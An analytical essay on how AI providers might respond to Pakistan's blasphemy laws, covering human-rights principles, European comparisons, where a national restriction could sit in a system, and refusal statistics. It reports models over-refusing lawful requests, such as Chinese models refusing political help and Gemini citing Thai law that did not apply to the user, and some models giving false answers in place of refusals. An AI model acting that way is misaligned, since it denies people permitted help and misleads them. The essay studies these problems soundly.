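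Under *Guiding Principle 23*, as reproduced by Global NAPs, a company should obey applicable law and respect human rights wherever it operates. If it cannot fully do both, it should "seek ways to honour the principles" of human rights. It should also treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as seriously as the risk of breaking the law. The official commentary adds that a company facing such a conflict should respect rights as far as circumstances allow and be able to show what it did.

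Reuters Events fairly calls this a partial answer, because it leaves open what a company should do when obeying the law would violate someone's rights. BIICL, a British legal research institute, lists the company's main options: complying in a different way, challenging the law, delaying, "responsible non-compliance", and leaving the country.

The Global Network Initiative's principles are more practical, though they apply only to companies that join. Members agree to ask governments to put demands in writing and state the legal basis, to interpret those demands narrowly, and to seek changes or go to court when a demand appears to conflict with domestic law or human rights. Where the law allows, they also agree to tell users when they have removed content because of a government demand.

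If the PTA ordered a provider to hide one shared answer that mocked Muhammad, narrow compliance could be consistent with these principles. An order to stop answering questions about the Prophet's life would be much harder to justify, because under General Comment 34, restrictions on internet services should target specific content. A company should also be most willing to challenge this kind of order in court.

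It would be even more serious if the NCCIA demanded the name of the student who had asked for the summary, because by handing it over the provider might contribute to a death sentence for a question about a book. The Guiding Principles treat that kind of risk as a compliance matter, so senior lawyers should handle it rather than a local sales manager.

### The case for deferring to Pakistan

#### Self-government

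Pakistan's constitution bars parliament from passing laws that conflict with Islam, and the Federal Shariat Court has ruled that Islam requires death for defiling the Prophet's name. A foreign company that disregards the blasphemy law is therefore also disregarding the country's constitutional order. The Covenant allows restrictions for public order and morals. The Committee did not adopt its view that these exceptions leave almost no room for blasphemy laws until July 2011, a year after Pakistan ratified the Covenant. Many governments appear to disagree with the Committee, since 89 countries have blasphemy laws, according to Humanists UK's *Choose human rights, not blasphemy laws* (2024).

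The best reply is that Pakistan withdrew its reservation to Article 19 in September 2011, two months after the Committee adopted General Comment 34. It could have kept the reservation, or replaced it with a narrower one that protected the blasphemy laws.

That reply is weaker because, according to Courting the Law's *Treaty Review Of The International Covenant On Civil And Political Rights*, Pakistan withdrew most of its reservations after the European Union threatened its access to trade benefits. Governments often accept treaty duties in return for something, and those duties are still binding. But a Pakistani could reasonably say that the country never freely agreed to give up its blasphemy laws.

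#### The company's lack of a mandate

Nobody in Pakistan elected the executives of an American AI company. If they may disregard Section 295-C on human rights grounds, a Chinese company could disregard German law based on its own theory of rights. States would then lose control over services their citizens use every day.

This objection would be serious against a provider that defied a valid order. It is weaker against one that is waiting for an order, because that provider has not overruled anybody. A provider that refuses in advance also lacks a mandate, since Pakistani voters did not ask it to decide which parts of Islamic history the student may read. The Covenant is a better basis for a provider's decision than its executives' opinions, because Pakistan has ratified the Covenant.

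This answer is incomplete once a Pakistani court upholds a clear order. A provider that still refuses to comply puts its own reading of the treaty above a judge's. That might be right when someone's life is at risk, but neither the Guiding Principles nor the Global Network Initiative gives a provider the authority of a court.

#### Offence and public order

Many Muslims love the Prophet more than their own families, and an insult to him hurts them in a way that a secular engineer may find hard to appreciate. The violence over such insults is also real. If one paragraph from an assistant could cause a riot that killed ten people, it would be strange to insist that the user's right to the paragraph mattered more than those ten lives.

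In most such cases, though, the violence comes from the people who took offence. If the state silences the speaker, every group learns that it can suppress speech it dislikes by threatening violence. Police can instead arrest the people who make the threats, as they have begun to do in Pakistan.

But this doesn't help a bystander killed by a mob. If a particular text was spreading during a riot and police couldn't protect people, a provider would have good reason to stop producing copies of it for a few days. Article 19(3) allows that kind of measure, which would be much narrower than a permanent refusal to discuss the subject.

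#### Domestic support

Both houses of parliament voted in 2023 to increase the penalty for insulting the Prophet's family and companions, which would have been very unlikely if the blasphemy laws were unpopular. A provider that ignores public opinion may seem to consider Pakistanis too backward to govern themselves.

Human rights exist partly to protect people from majorities, and an Ahmadi does not lose freedom of religion because most voters are Sunni. Support for the law is also hard to measure in a country where a governor's bodyguard killed him for opposing it. Still, most Pakistanis would quite likely support some ban on insulting the Prophet even if they could speak without fear. If so, the provider would be siding with a minority and should admit this.

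### E.S. v. Austria

The best legal support for Pakistan's position comes from Europe. In 2009 an Austrian woman, whom the courts call E.S., gave seminars on Islam at an institute of the right-wing Freedom Party. About thirty people attended each one, including an undercover journalist. Referring to Muhammad's marriage to Aisha, she said that he "liked to do it with children" and asked what to call it if not paedophilia. Prosecutors charged her with inciting hatred. In February 2011 a Vienna court instead convicted her of disparaging religious doctrines and fined her €480.

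In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of E.S. v. Austria* (2018), seven judges unanimously held that the conviction did not violate her freedom of expression. They reasoned as follows:

- European countries have no common view on how far to protect religious feelings, so each has a wide "margin of appreciation", or room for its own judgment.
- Austrian courts were better placed to judge what would disturb religious peace in Austria.
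- Her remarks were value judgments without enough factual basis, and she had not made them as part of an objective debate about child marriage.
- The fine was near the bottom of the legal range.

In *E.S. v Austria*, the European Court of Human Rights quotes General Comment 34's paragraph on blasphemy laws and then reaches a result that is hard to reconcile with it. Bougiakiotis (2018) accuses the Court of double standards. Pakistan could make a similar complaint about Austria, which formally objected to Pakistan's plan to subordinate Article 19 of the ICCPR to Sharia in June 2011, four months after a Vienna court convicted E.S.

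The ruling does not bind Pakistan, because it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. The UN Human Rights Committee also expressly rejects the margin of appreciation in this field. The bigger problem for defenders of 295-C is that the section would probably fail the European test too. The judges gave weight to the public setting, the lack of neutral information and the small fine. They also said that believers must tolerate the denial of their beliefs and even the spread of doctrines hostile to their faith. That reasoning would almost certainly allow a neutral, private summary for a student and rule out a mandatory death sentence.

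Pakistan could make better use of the ruling if it replaced 295-C with a narrow offence of publicly and abusively insulting the Prophet, punishable by a fine. The risk of violence is greater in Lahore than in Vienna, so a court that defers to local judgment would have more reason to do so. A provider that followed the Committee would still object to such a law. It would be choosing the stricter of two respectable interpretations and would have to apply the same one to users in Austria.

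### Germany's ban on Holocaust denial

A test that Pakistan's law failed and every European law passed would be suspect. Section 130(3) of the German Criminal Code makes it a crime to approve of, deny or play down the Nazis' genocide. The table compares it with the Austrian and Pakistani offences.

| | Pakistan, 295-C | Austria, Article 188 | Germany, 130(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the speech be public? | No | Yes | Yes, or at a meeting |
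| Required effect | None | Likely to arouse "justified indignation" | Capable of disturbing the public peace |
| Exception for scholarship | No | Not in the text | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | Death, with no alternative | Six months in prison | Five years in prison |

The German law is more proportionate, and it is clearer because its subject is definite. It also protects living people, since Holocaust denial typically accuses Jews of inventing the murder of their own families.

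The German law does not easily pass this test. General Comment 34 states that the Covenant does not permit general bans on "an incorrect interpretation of past events". The Committee cites its decision on Robert Faurisson, a French academic convicted for denying that the Nazis used gas chambers to kill Jews. In 1996 the Committee found no violation, because his statements could strengthen antisemitism and the restriction protected Jews from it. The German law is therefore compatible with the Covenant when prosecutors use it against speech that stirs up hatred of Jews, but its compatibility is doubtful when they use it against someone who is merely wrong about history.

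Under this method, therefore, 295-C and 298-C fail, as does Austria's law as it stood in 2018, and only some uses of Germany's law pass. The results differ because the laws differ in their penalties, in whether they discriminate, and in their link to harm. A sceptic could reply that Western lawyers shaped the idea that hatred of people matters more than insults to the sacred. That may be partly true, and a believer who thinks insulting the Prophet is worse than insulting any living person has no reason to see the distinction as neutral.

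A provider can also be biased in how it applies a fair test. Suppose a student in Berlin asks for a summary of a Holocaust denier's book for a history essay. German law exempts research and teaching, and a summary that attributes the claims to their author does not itself deny the Holocaust. The student should get an answer, as should the student in Lahore. If the provider refuses in Berlin without an order because German law seems respectable, but requires a written order before refusing in Pakistan, it is favouring the Western law.

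## Choosing where the restriction sits

Suppose the PTA orders a provider to stop its assistant from writing poems that mock Muhammad when the user is in Pakistan, and the provider complies. It is doubtful that the PTA could issue an order about answers nobody has written yet, but the engineers who received this one would have to choose where in the system to put the refusal. Their choice would determine how many people outside Pakistan were also refused the poems, and how quickly the company could reverse the change if a court cancelled the order.

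| Place | How it works | Spread beyond Pakistan | Reversal | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training makes the model likely to refuse | Potentially every user and every copy | Slow; impossible for copies that others have downloaded | Nobody can read the rule, but anyone can test the model |
| System prompt | The server adds an instruction for users who appear to be in Pakistan | People whose location the server gets wrong | Minutes | The company's staff |
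| Filter | A separate program blocks requests or answers | People whose location the server gets wrong | Minutes | The company's staff, who can also count the blocks |
| National version | The provider adapts a copy of the model and sends Pakistani users to it | Anywhere the provider or its partner offers the copy | Quick if users can return to the global model | The provider and perhaps a government customer |
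| Withdrawal | The provider turns away Pakistani connections, phone numbers and payment cards | Pakistanis abroad who still have those numbers or cards | Quick | Everyone can see it |

If an order concerns a single shared conversation, the company only needs to hide that link from viewers in Pakistan, as a social network would.

### Training the refusal into the weights

A model's weights are billions of numbers that determine which words it is likely to produce. To put the refusal there, a provider gives the model many requests for such poems and the responses it should prefer, and software adjusts the numbers until a refusal becomes likely. To remove the refusal, the provider has to train the model again and check that nothing else has changed, because there is no line of code to delete.

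The provider could train the model to refuse only when the system prompt places the user in Pakistan. But training often changes a model's behavior beyond the cases it covers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave unexpectedly in new situations. A model trained heavily to refuse users in Pakistan could also become reluctant to discuss the Prophet's life with users in Toronto.

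If a company publishes its model's weights for others to download, the weights are the worst place to put a national rule. The company can correct its own service but can't recall the downloaded copies. A university in Leeds that runs a copy could apply a Pakistani rule without knowing it.

### Instructions and filters for one country

When the restriction sits in the system prompt, the provider's server looks up the student's apparent country at the start of a conversation. If it is Pakistan, the server adds an instruction such as "Do not write text that insults a religious figure," which a student in Toronto would not get. An employee can delete the instruction in minutes. But the model interprets the instruction afresh each time, so it may refuse the poem one day and write it the next, or treat a historian's doubts about the Prophet's biographers as an insult.

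A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model that sorts text into categories. An input filter checks the request, and an output filter checks the answer before the user gets it. The same request to summarise a critical biography can produce a scholarly summary or an abusive one, so an input filter cannot reliably separate the two cases. An output filter can check the summary itself, but the provider then pays to generate some answers that it blocks.

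Some Chinese services already have controls outside the model. Alibaba's Qwen service can return an error message that a request failed data inspection. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Pan and Xu, reports that certain prompts caused Baidu's Ernie Bot to suggest changing the topic, after which the earlier conversation disappeared from the chat history. A user who notices the missing conversation at least knows that something happened, but gets no explanation.

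If a provider must block a whole class of text, an output filter is usually the best place for the rule. Staff can count what it blocks, read a sample and switch it off, whereas an instruction in a system prompt leaves no record of the answers it prevented. However, a log that links blocked requests to named accounts puts those users at risk. A filter also tends to remove the whole answer. A provider can reduce this loss by having the model try again without the offending passage, so that the student loses only a paragraph of the summary.

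### Chinese speech rules in exported models

China provides the best evidence of how one country's speech rules affect models used elsewhere. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that harms the nation's image. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment before release. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed the mandatory registration, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia.

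Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, and generally asked each question 100 times. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Refusals were less common in English, but language mattered much less than where the developer was based.

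The gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so it probably doesn't come from weaker technology or general caution. The version of ChatGLM in the study predates the 2023 measures, which suggests that regulation increased refusals, though one model from an academic group is weak evidence.

Some models gave false answers instead of refusing. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. For a student, a false answer is worse than a refusal because the student can't tell from it that information is missing.

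*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* tested newer models, including Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The main experiment used 72 English requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, such as organising a petition or writing a guide to a pension reform, and set each one in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place.

| Models | Refused when set in China | Refused when set in a foreign democracy | Refused when set in a fictional place |
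|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the same request named Chinese cities instead, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

The 24.0% refusal rate matters most for people outside China, because the American models refused none of the same requests. A trade unionist in Lahore who wanted help with a lawful petition might be refused because the Chinese government fears organised crowds. However, the experiment did not include Pakistan and can't show why a particular model refused.

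The study also can't show how much of the effect is in the weights, because the researchers counted blocks by a platform's content review as refusals. Some of it probably is, since the two open-weight models, one Chinese and one American, also refused more often when the request was set in China. The large American models showed the same pattern more weakly, and they presumably had no Chinese regulator to satisfy. A model can evidently come to refuse more requests about a country without anyone writing a rule for it.

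The Chinese models also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government but did not involve organising anyone. Yet when the researchers asked the models, in Chinese, to classify such requests instead of fulfilling them, three of the four recognised 95% as harmless in this sense. Similarly, a model might refuse to write either a history of Muhammad or an insult to him, even if it can tell them apart.

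Refusals can also spread to products that other companies build on these models. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. If that refusal is in the model's weights, a Lahore travel agency's app built on DeepSeek would also refuse, and neither the agency nor its customers would know why.

Answers can also vary by language, even if nobody intended a national rule. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compared refusals to questions about political figures. Two Russian models refused very often in Russian, Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese, and Qwen, DeepSeek and the French model Mistral refused most in Arabic. Some of these refusals were only statements that the model did not know the person. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reported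 that researchers got answers more favourable to Beijing from GPT-4o and Claude Opus in Chinese than in English. State media in the training text is a likely cause. Before adding any rule for Pakistan, a provider should compare what its assistant already writes about the Prophet in Urdu, Punjabi and English.

### Applying the strictest rule everywhere

A company could avoid geofences by training one model to obey the strictest law among all the countries it serves. Pakistan's parliament would then decide what the model could tell people in Toronto about Muhammad, and Thailand's parliament would decide what it could tell them about the Thai king. Any country the company serves could tighten the rule for every user by passing a stricter law, but countries with more permissive laws could not loosen it.

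Suppose, for illustration, that 50 countries each prohibit answers to a different 0.1% of requests. If each rule applies only in its own country, each user loses 0.1% of answers, but if all 50 rules are built into one model used everywhere, each user loses 5%. Laws overlap, so the real total would be lower than 5%, but the losses would fall mainly on history, religion and politics.

Some laws also contradict each other. India and Pakistan both punish people for publishing maps that depart from the official one, and each country's official map shows Kashmir as part of that country. No map of the region can satisfy both laws, so a model that obeyed every country's laws would have to refuse to draw one, even for a schoolchild in Peru.

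A single worldwide rule avoids errors in locating users. It is reasonable for material that nearly every country prohibits for good reason, such as sexual images of children, but Section 295-C has no comparable support.

### Working out who is in Pakistan

System prompts and filters that apply only in Pakistan depend on a geofence, and every location signal makes mistakes.

| Signal | Who gets the restriction by mistake | Who in Pakistan escapes it |
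|---|---|---|
| Internet address | A traveller in London whose Pakistani phone still sends data through its home network | VPN users and visitors with foreign SIM cards |
| Account country | The postgraduate in Manchester who never updated it | A resident of Karachi with an account from Dubai |
| Phone number | Emigrants who keep a Pakistani number to talk to their families | Anyone who registered with a foreign number |
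| Language | Urdu speakers in India or Britain | Anyone who writes in English, Punjabi or Pashto |

Even a small error rate in the location check can affect many people, because most of an assistant's users are outside Pakistan. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an assistant has 500 million users, 5 million of them in Pakistan, and that the check wrongly places one in every thousand of the rest in Pakistan. It would then restrict 495,000 people in other countries, or about one for every ten users in Pakistan.

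The internet address at the time of the request is the closest match to an order about access within Pakistan. A provider will restrict fewer people by mistake if it also requires the account country to be Pakistan, but more people in Pakistan will then escape the rule, which the PTA might not accept. GPS would be more accurate, but the provider would have to collect a record of where its users had been.

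Blocking all VPNs would stop some people from avoiding the rule, but it would also cut off journalists, travellers and office workers whose employers require a VPN. Unless an order specifically demands a VPN block, a provider should accept that some users will get around the geofence.

#### Urdu as a proxy for Pakistan

Urdu is a poor signal that a user is in Pakistan, even though it is the national language. Only about 22 million of the 241 million people in Pakistan's 2023 census, or roughly 9%, had it as their mother tongue, while India's 2011 census recorded about 51 million native speakers. If everyone wrote to the assistant in their mother tongue, a rule that applied to Urdu would restrict more than twice as many Indians as Pakistanis and would miss about 91% of Pakistan's population.

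People don't always write in their mother tongue. Many Pakistanis learn Urdu at school, and many write to an assistant in English. The student in Lahore probably speaks Punjabi at home and has to hand in the essay in English, so the rule would not apply. A student in Lucknow, in northern India, who wrote the same request in Urdu would get a refusal because of another country's law.

#### Products that other companies build

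The student's homework app might send its requests from a server in Frankfurt, and the provider would then see a German address. A firm in Karachi might answer customers in Toronto through a server in Pakistan, and those customers would get the Pakistani restriction. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec states that, in applications built by outside developers, the assistant cannot know whether there is a separate end user.

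OpenAI can also insert system messages that a developer may not know about. If one of these messages contained a country-specific rule, the Karachi firm might spend days looking for a fault in its own software. A provider could require developers to pass on each user's country, but even small apps would then have to collect that information. The provider should exclude outside products from the restriction unless an order clearly covers them. If it can't exclude them, it should at least tell developers what the rule is and when it applies.

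### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI's published commitments limit where it could put such a rule, although they are not fully consistent. The October 2025 Spec allows localisation to override only its weakest defaults, with an exception for "legal compliance". In its February 2026 post on localisation, OpenAI says that localisation will not override the Spec's binding rules, including the rule on objectivity, and does not include that exception.

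Yet in the same post, OpenAI promises to label content it omits for legal reasons, so it evidently expects to omit some. It also promises to identify any information it adds. The most sensible reading is that OpenAI may leave out a passage because of a law, as long as it says so, but may not rewrite the rest to suit a government.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, adds that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, the company will never use system messages to "intentionally compromise objectivity". A hidden instruction to leave the criticism out of a critical biography would seem to break that promise, even if Pakistani law required it. A filter that removed the criticism might not, because the Spec, according to the article, describes the model and not the entire product. The student would lose the same passage either way. The promise to label omissions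 is more useful here because it covers content that a filter removes.

OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the overall approach similar. The "red-line principles", which apply wherever anyone uses OpenAI's models, did not change, but the explanation of the purpose of the top-level rules now puts more emphasis on not "violating applicable laws". If Section 295-C counts as an applicable law when the student is in Lahore, neither the student nor a developer could override a refusal based on it. A provider or developer that depends on this point should ask OpenAI for a written answer.

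Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's Claude Constitution, which describes how the company's models should behave and emphasises character and virtue. A model that relies more on judgement might handle the biography sensibly, but outsiders would find it harder to predict how it would treat a law that conflicts with its stated values. A Turkish court order about certain Grok posts led xAI to talk about updating the model itself.

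A business or university that is choosing between OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI should ask each of them:

- Has any country's speech law affected the weights of the global model?
- Which location signals switch on a national rule, and how can a user correct a mistake?
- Do national rules apply to outside developers' products?
- Will the company publish government demands and the number of answers it withholds because of them?

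### The version for the United Arab Emirates

On the day OpenAI published its localisation post, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that the company was working on a separate version of ChatGPT for the UAE's government. G42 is an AI conglomerate chaired by the president's brother, who is also the country's national security adviser. OpenAI planned to adapt an existing model through post-training, which is further training after the main and most expensive stage. The new version would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would present a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

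The general public in the UAE would still have the global ChatGPT. OpenAI planned to withhold content that Emirati law prohibited and to inform the user.

The main advantage of a separate national version is that it keeps one government's restrictions out of everyone else's model. But post-training puts those restrictions into the national version's weights, where outsiders can't read them, and the provider has to repeat the work whenever it adopts a new model. A government that pays for its own version can also ask for more than its laws require, such as a "political line". That would affect the model's emphasis and opinions, which a notice about missing content wouldn't reveal.

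OpenAI's promise not to change the balance of facts covers products it offers directly to consumers, so it may not protect civil servants who use a version made for their government. If Pakistan's government bought a similar version for its universities, the student in Lahore might get the official view of the biography with no sign that another view exists.

Details were still under discussion when Albergotti wrote, so the report is evidence of what OpenAI was willing to negotiate in February 2026. A provider that wants to cite it as a precedent should first find out what G42 actually received.

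### Persecution and Section 298-C

OpenAI's red lines rule out any use of its models to facilitate persecution. Section 298-C makes it a crime for Ahmadis to call their faith Islam. If the PTA ordered OpenAI to apply that section in ChatGPT, the company would have to decide whether a refusal to help an Ahmadi counts as persecution.

OpenAI lists persecution alongside genocide and torture as a severe harm. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, defines persecution as an intentional and severe deprivation of fundamental rights because of a group's identity. A company lawyer could argue that an assistant declining to write a notice for Friday prayers is much less serious, since the worshipper can write it by hand. OpenAI could also avoid asking users about their religion by refusing to help anyone in Pakistan write a text that describes Ahmadis as Muslims.

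This argument leaves out the fact that the refusal would help enforce a law that imprisons people for describing their own religion. If the assistant refused everyone, it would not have to identify Ahmadis, but they would still bear most of the loss, because few other people need such texts. OpenAI also promises not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion". That promise is easier to apply than the ban on persecution, because withholding help from the followers of one faith is targeted exclusion on any ordinary reading.

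OpenAI therefore can't enforce Section 298-C without breaking its red lines. If Pakistan ordered it to, it would have to contest the order, accept a block or leave the country.

However, the 2025 Spec instructs the model to "default to inaction" when two top-level principles conflict. Suppose an Ahmadi asks for the notice, and the model treats both violating Section 298-C and assisting persecution by refusing as prohibited. Inaction would mean not writing the notice, which is what Section 298-C requires. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to instruct its models in advance not to treat Section 298-C as a reason to refuse.

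## Writing the rule and measuring what it wrongly refuses

Wherever a provider puts a restriction, it has to write down what the assistant should refuse. A blasphemy rule could be as broad as everything Section 295-C might cover or as narrow as the single item an order names. The broadest rule would block far more historians, lawyers and worshippers than people looking for an insult.

### Three candidate rules

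A provider could give its assistant, or the team that trains its filter, any of these instructions for users in Pakistan:

- The broad rule: "Refuse any request if its text or the answer could be called a direct or indirect insult to the Prophet Muhammad."
- The insult rule: "Refuse requests for deliberate insults to the Prophet Muhammad. Answer everything else."
- The order rule: "Withhold the items listed in the attached order, and nothing else. Delete this rule when the order lapses."

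The order rule can't exist without an order, so the comparison below uses a hypothetical one in which the PTA tells the provider to hide one shared conversation containing a poem mocking Muhammad. The table shows how a careful person would apply each rule. A real model would make further mistakes.

| Request | Broad rule | Insult rule | Order rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student wants a critical biography of Muhammad summarised for a history essay | Refuse, or omit the criticism | Answer | Answer |
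| A pastor wants a creed explained, including why Christians call Jesus the only saviour | Refuse | Answer | Answer |
| An Ahmadi wants help with a notice for Friday prayers | Unclear | Answer | Answer |
| A defence lawyer wants a brief that discusses the words in the charge | Refuse | Answer | Answer |
| A reader wants a news summary of a blasphemy trial | Answer without the alleged words | Answer | Answer |
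| A shopkeeper wants a translation of a message that accuses him of blasphemy and threatens to burn his shop | Refuse | Answer | Answer |
| A forum moderator asks whether a reported comment is abusive | Refuse | Answer | Answer |
| A novelist wants a scene in which a bitter character renounces Islam | Refuse | Unclear | Answer |
| A user pastes a draft post and asks whether it could lead to arrest | Refuse | Answer | Answer |
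| A user asks for a poem insulting Muhammad | Refuse | Refuse | Answer, unless the provider's worldwide policy forbids it |

The broad rule refuses or cuts nine of the ten requests, and only one of the nine is for an insult. Some of the other eight come from people in danger. The shopkeeper may have minutes to find out what the message says. The user with the draft post is trying to stay out of trouble, and a refusal would withhold a warning that might help.

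The Ahmadi's notice doesn't fall under Section 295-C if it only gives a time and a place. But a complainant could argue that any faith with a later prophet insults Muhammad, and a model instructed to avoid indirect insults might refuse to write the notice for the same reason. A provider that has decided not to enforce the anti-Ahmadi sections should explicitly tell the model to write such notices.

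OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec has a worldwide exception under which the assistant should translate, summarise or classify text that the user supplies, even if it would not be allowed to write such text itself. The user already has the text, so a translation adds little harm. The exception would cover the threatening message, the moderator's comment, the draft post, and the charge sheet if the lawyer pastes it in. A provider that adopts the insult rule should copy the exception into it.

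The novel is the hardest case because fiction needs characters who say cruel things, but a user can also use a story to disguise an insult. A workable test is to remove the character's name and see what is left. The assistant should write the page if it is still about a man losing his faith. If only abuse remains, the story was probably a pretext.

### What a prompt shows about intent

The insult rule depends on the word "deliberate", so the model has to judge someone's state of mind. Pakistan's courts needed about twenty years, with witnesses and three medical boards, to do that for the two brothers with bipolar disorder. A model has to do it in a few seconds, using a few sentences from a stranger and perhaps some earlier messages.

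A model would also have to predict what a user will do with a text that doesn't exist yet, whereas a judge decides what someone meant by something they have already done. A request for the harshest things critics have written about Muhammad could come from an imam preparing a rebuttal or from a man who wants to provoke his neighbours. The assistant could ask which it is, but both can answer that they are writing an essay, so in practice the assistant would catch only the people who admit to bad intentions.

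A provider could fairly reply that it isn't convicting anyone. Declining to write a poem is a much smaller step than a prison sentence, so it needs much less proof. That is a good reason to let a model refuse on limited evidence, but a poor reason to have the rule claim that the user is malicious. The model can observe the text it is about to write, so the rule should describe that text:

"Do not write new text that consists mainly of abuse or ridicule of the Prophet Muhammad. Do report, explain, translate or assess other people's criticism and insults. Do write fiction, doctrine and history that some readers may find offensive."

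This version still leaves borderline cases, since people disagree about when satire becomes abuse. But two employees can read the same answer and argue about whether it breaks the rule, whereas they couldn't usefully argue about the user's motives.

### How many refusals would be correct

Even if a filter is accurate, most of its refusals will be wrong when very few people ask for what it is meant to stop. As an invented example, suppose users in Pakistan send an assistant 10 million requests about religion, and 1 in 10,000 is for an insult to the Prophet. Suppose a filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

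1. The requests for insults number 10,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,000.
2. The filter stops 95% of them, which is 950.
3. The other 9,999,000 requests are legitimate, and the filter stops 2% of them, which is 199,980.
4. It therefore refuses 200,930 requests in total, and 950 ÷ 200,930 = 0.47% of the refusals are correct.

The filter turns away about 210 people by mistake for every insult it prevents. A better catch rate hardly helps. If the filter caught all 1,000 requests for insults, the share of correct refusals would rise only to 0.50%. The rate of wrong flags matters much more:

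| Legitimate requests wrongly flagged | Wrong refusals | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 699,930 | 0.14% |
| 2% | 199,980 | 0.47% |
| 0.23% | about 23,000 | 4% |
| 0.05% | about 5,000 | 16% |
| 0.0095% | about 950 | 50% |

For half of its refusals to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 legitimate requests. Lowering the rate of wrong flags usually means missing more insults. If the filter flagged 0.05% of legitimate requests but caught only half of the insults, 9% of its refusals would be correct.

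The result also depends on how common requests for insults are, and no provider appears to have published that figure. If 1 in 100 religious requests sought an insult, 32% of the original filter's refusals would be correct, and the rest would still block legitimate requests.

The two lowest error rates above the break-even row come from real models, though not from blasphemy filters. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4 refused 0.05% of harmless test requests and Opus 4.1 refused 0.08%. The rate can rise again in a later model. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety* reports 0.23% for Opus 4.5 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Most of those refusals concerned subjects such as chemical weapons and cybersecurity, so the figures are of little use for judging refusals about religion. But they show that a provider can get close to one error in a thousand when it trains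 a model with that aim.

Filters that block a whole subject perform much worse. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis evaluated Claude Fable 5, the service switched to a weaker model on roughly 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that the model refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version says that the model itself rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but that separate filters would continue to block some harmless cybersecurity work as a safety margin.

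Anthropic accepts those errors because a successful attack on critical infrastructure could harm thousands of people. A similar argument would justify the broad rule only if the filter prevented real violence fairly often, and there appears to be no evidence that it would. A defender of the rule could argue that one insult might start a riot, and that preventing it is worth disappointing 210 users. But a user who wants to start a riot can write an insult without help, and most of the 950 texts would probably never be shared.

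### What audits of current models have found

No published audit seems to have tested requests about the Prophet from users in Pakistan. The closest evidence comes from studies of political controversy, hate speech and South Asian languages.

The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, gave eight chatbots 64 lawful but controversial prompts each. It asked for the arguments behind a position in 24 prompts and for a Facebook post promoting a position in the other 40. The topics included reparations for slavery and transgender athletes. The think tank counted answers that contradicted the request as refusals.

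| Model | Arguments answered | Facebook posts written | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 68% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 58% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 75% | 40% | 53% |

The six American and French models answered every request for arguments, and their only refusals were of requests for posts. This is encouraging for the student, who wants an account of what a biographer claims, but less so for an activist who wants to publish an argument against the blasphemy laws. Refusals have also fallen. Between a smaller test in February 2024 and the 2025 test, the share of prompts answered rose from 46% to 91% for Google's models and from 36% to 73% for Anthropic's. The researchers tested only in English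 and submitted each prompt once. Because there were no repeat runs, a difference of a few points between models may be chance.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is a larger study with more worrying results. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, collected 13,524 responses from ten models. When asked for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments, the models refused 14% of the time for five countries with permissive speech laws and 34% of the time for five restrictive countries, including Thailand and Saudi Arabia. The researchers sent every request from Australia, yet Gemini 3 Pro declined to make a flyer about the king of Thailand, citing Thai laws against insulting the monarchy that did not apply to the user.

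Pakistan wasn't one of the ten countries, and the result concerns a king rather than a prophet. Still, it suggests that a model may already refuse more requests about Muhammad than about Jesus, even without a rule requiring it. If a provider added the insult rule to such a model, the rule's errors would add to the model's existing ones.

Models also refuse some requests to work with other people's insults. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine mostly older models to rewrite hateful posts in neutral language, which reduces the harm in the text and is close to what a moderator might want. The models refused between about 3% and 32% of the time, depending on the model and the set of posts. These rates include responses that gave unnecessary moral advice, so outright refusals were less common.

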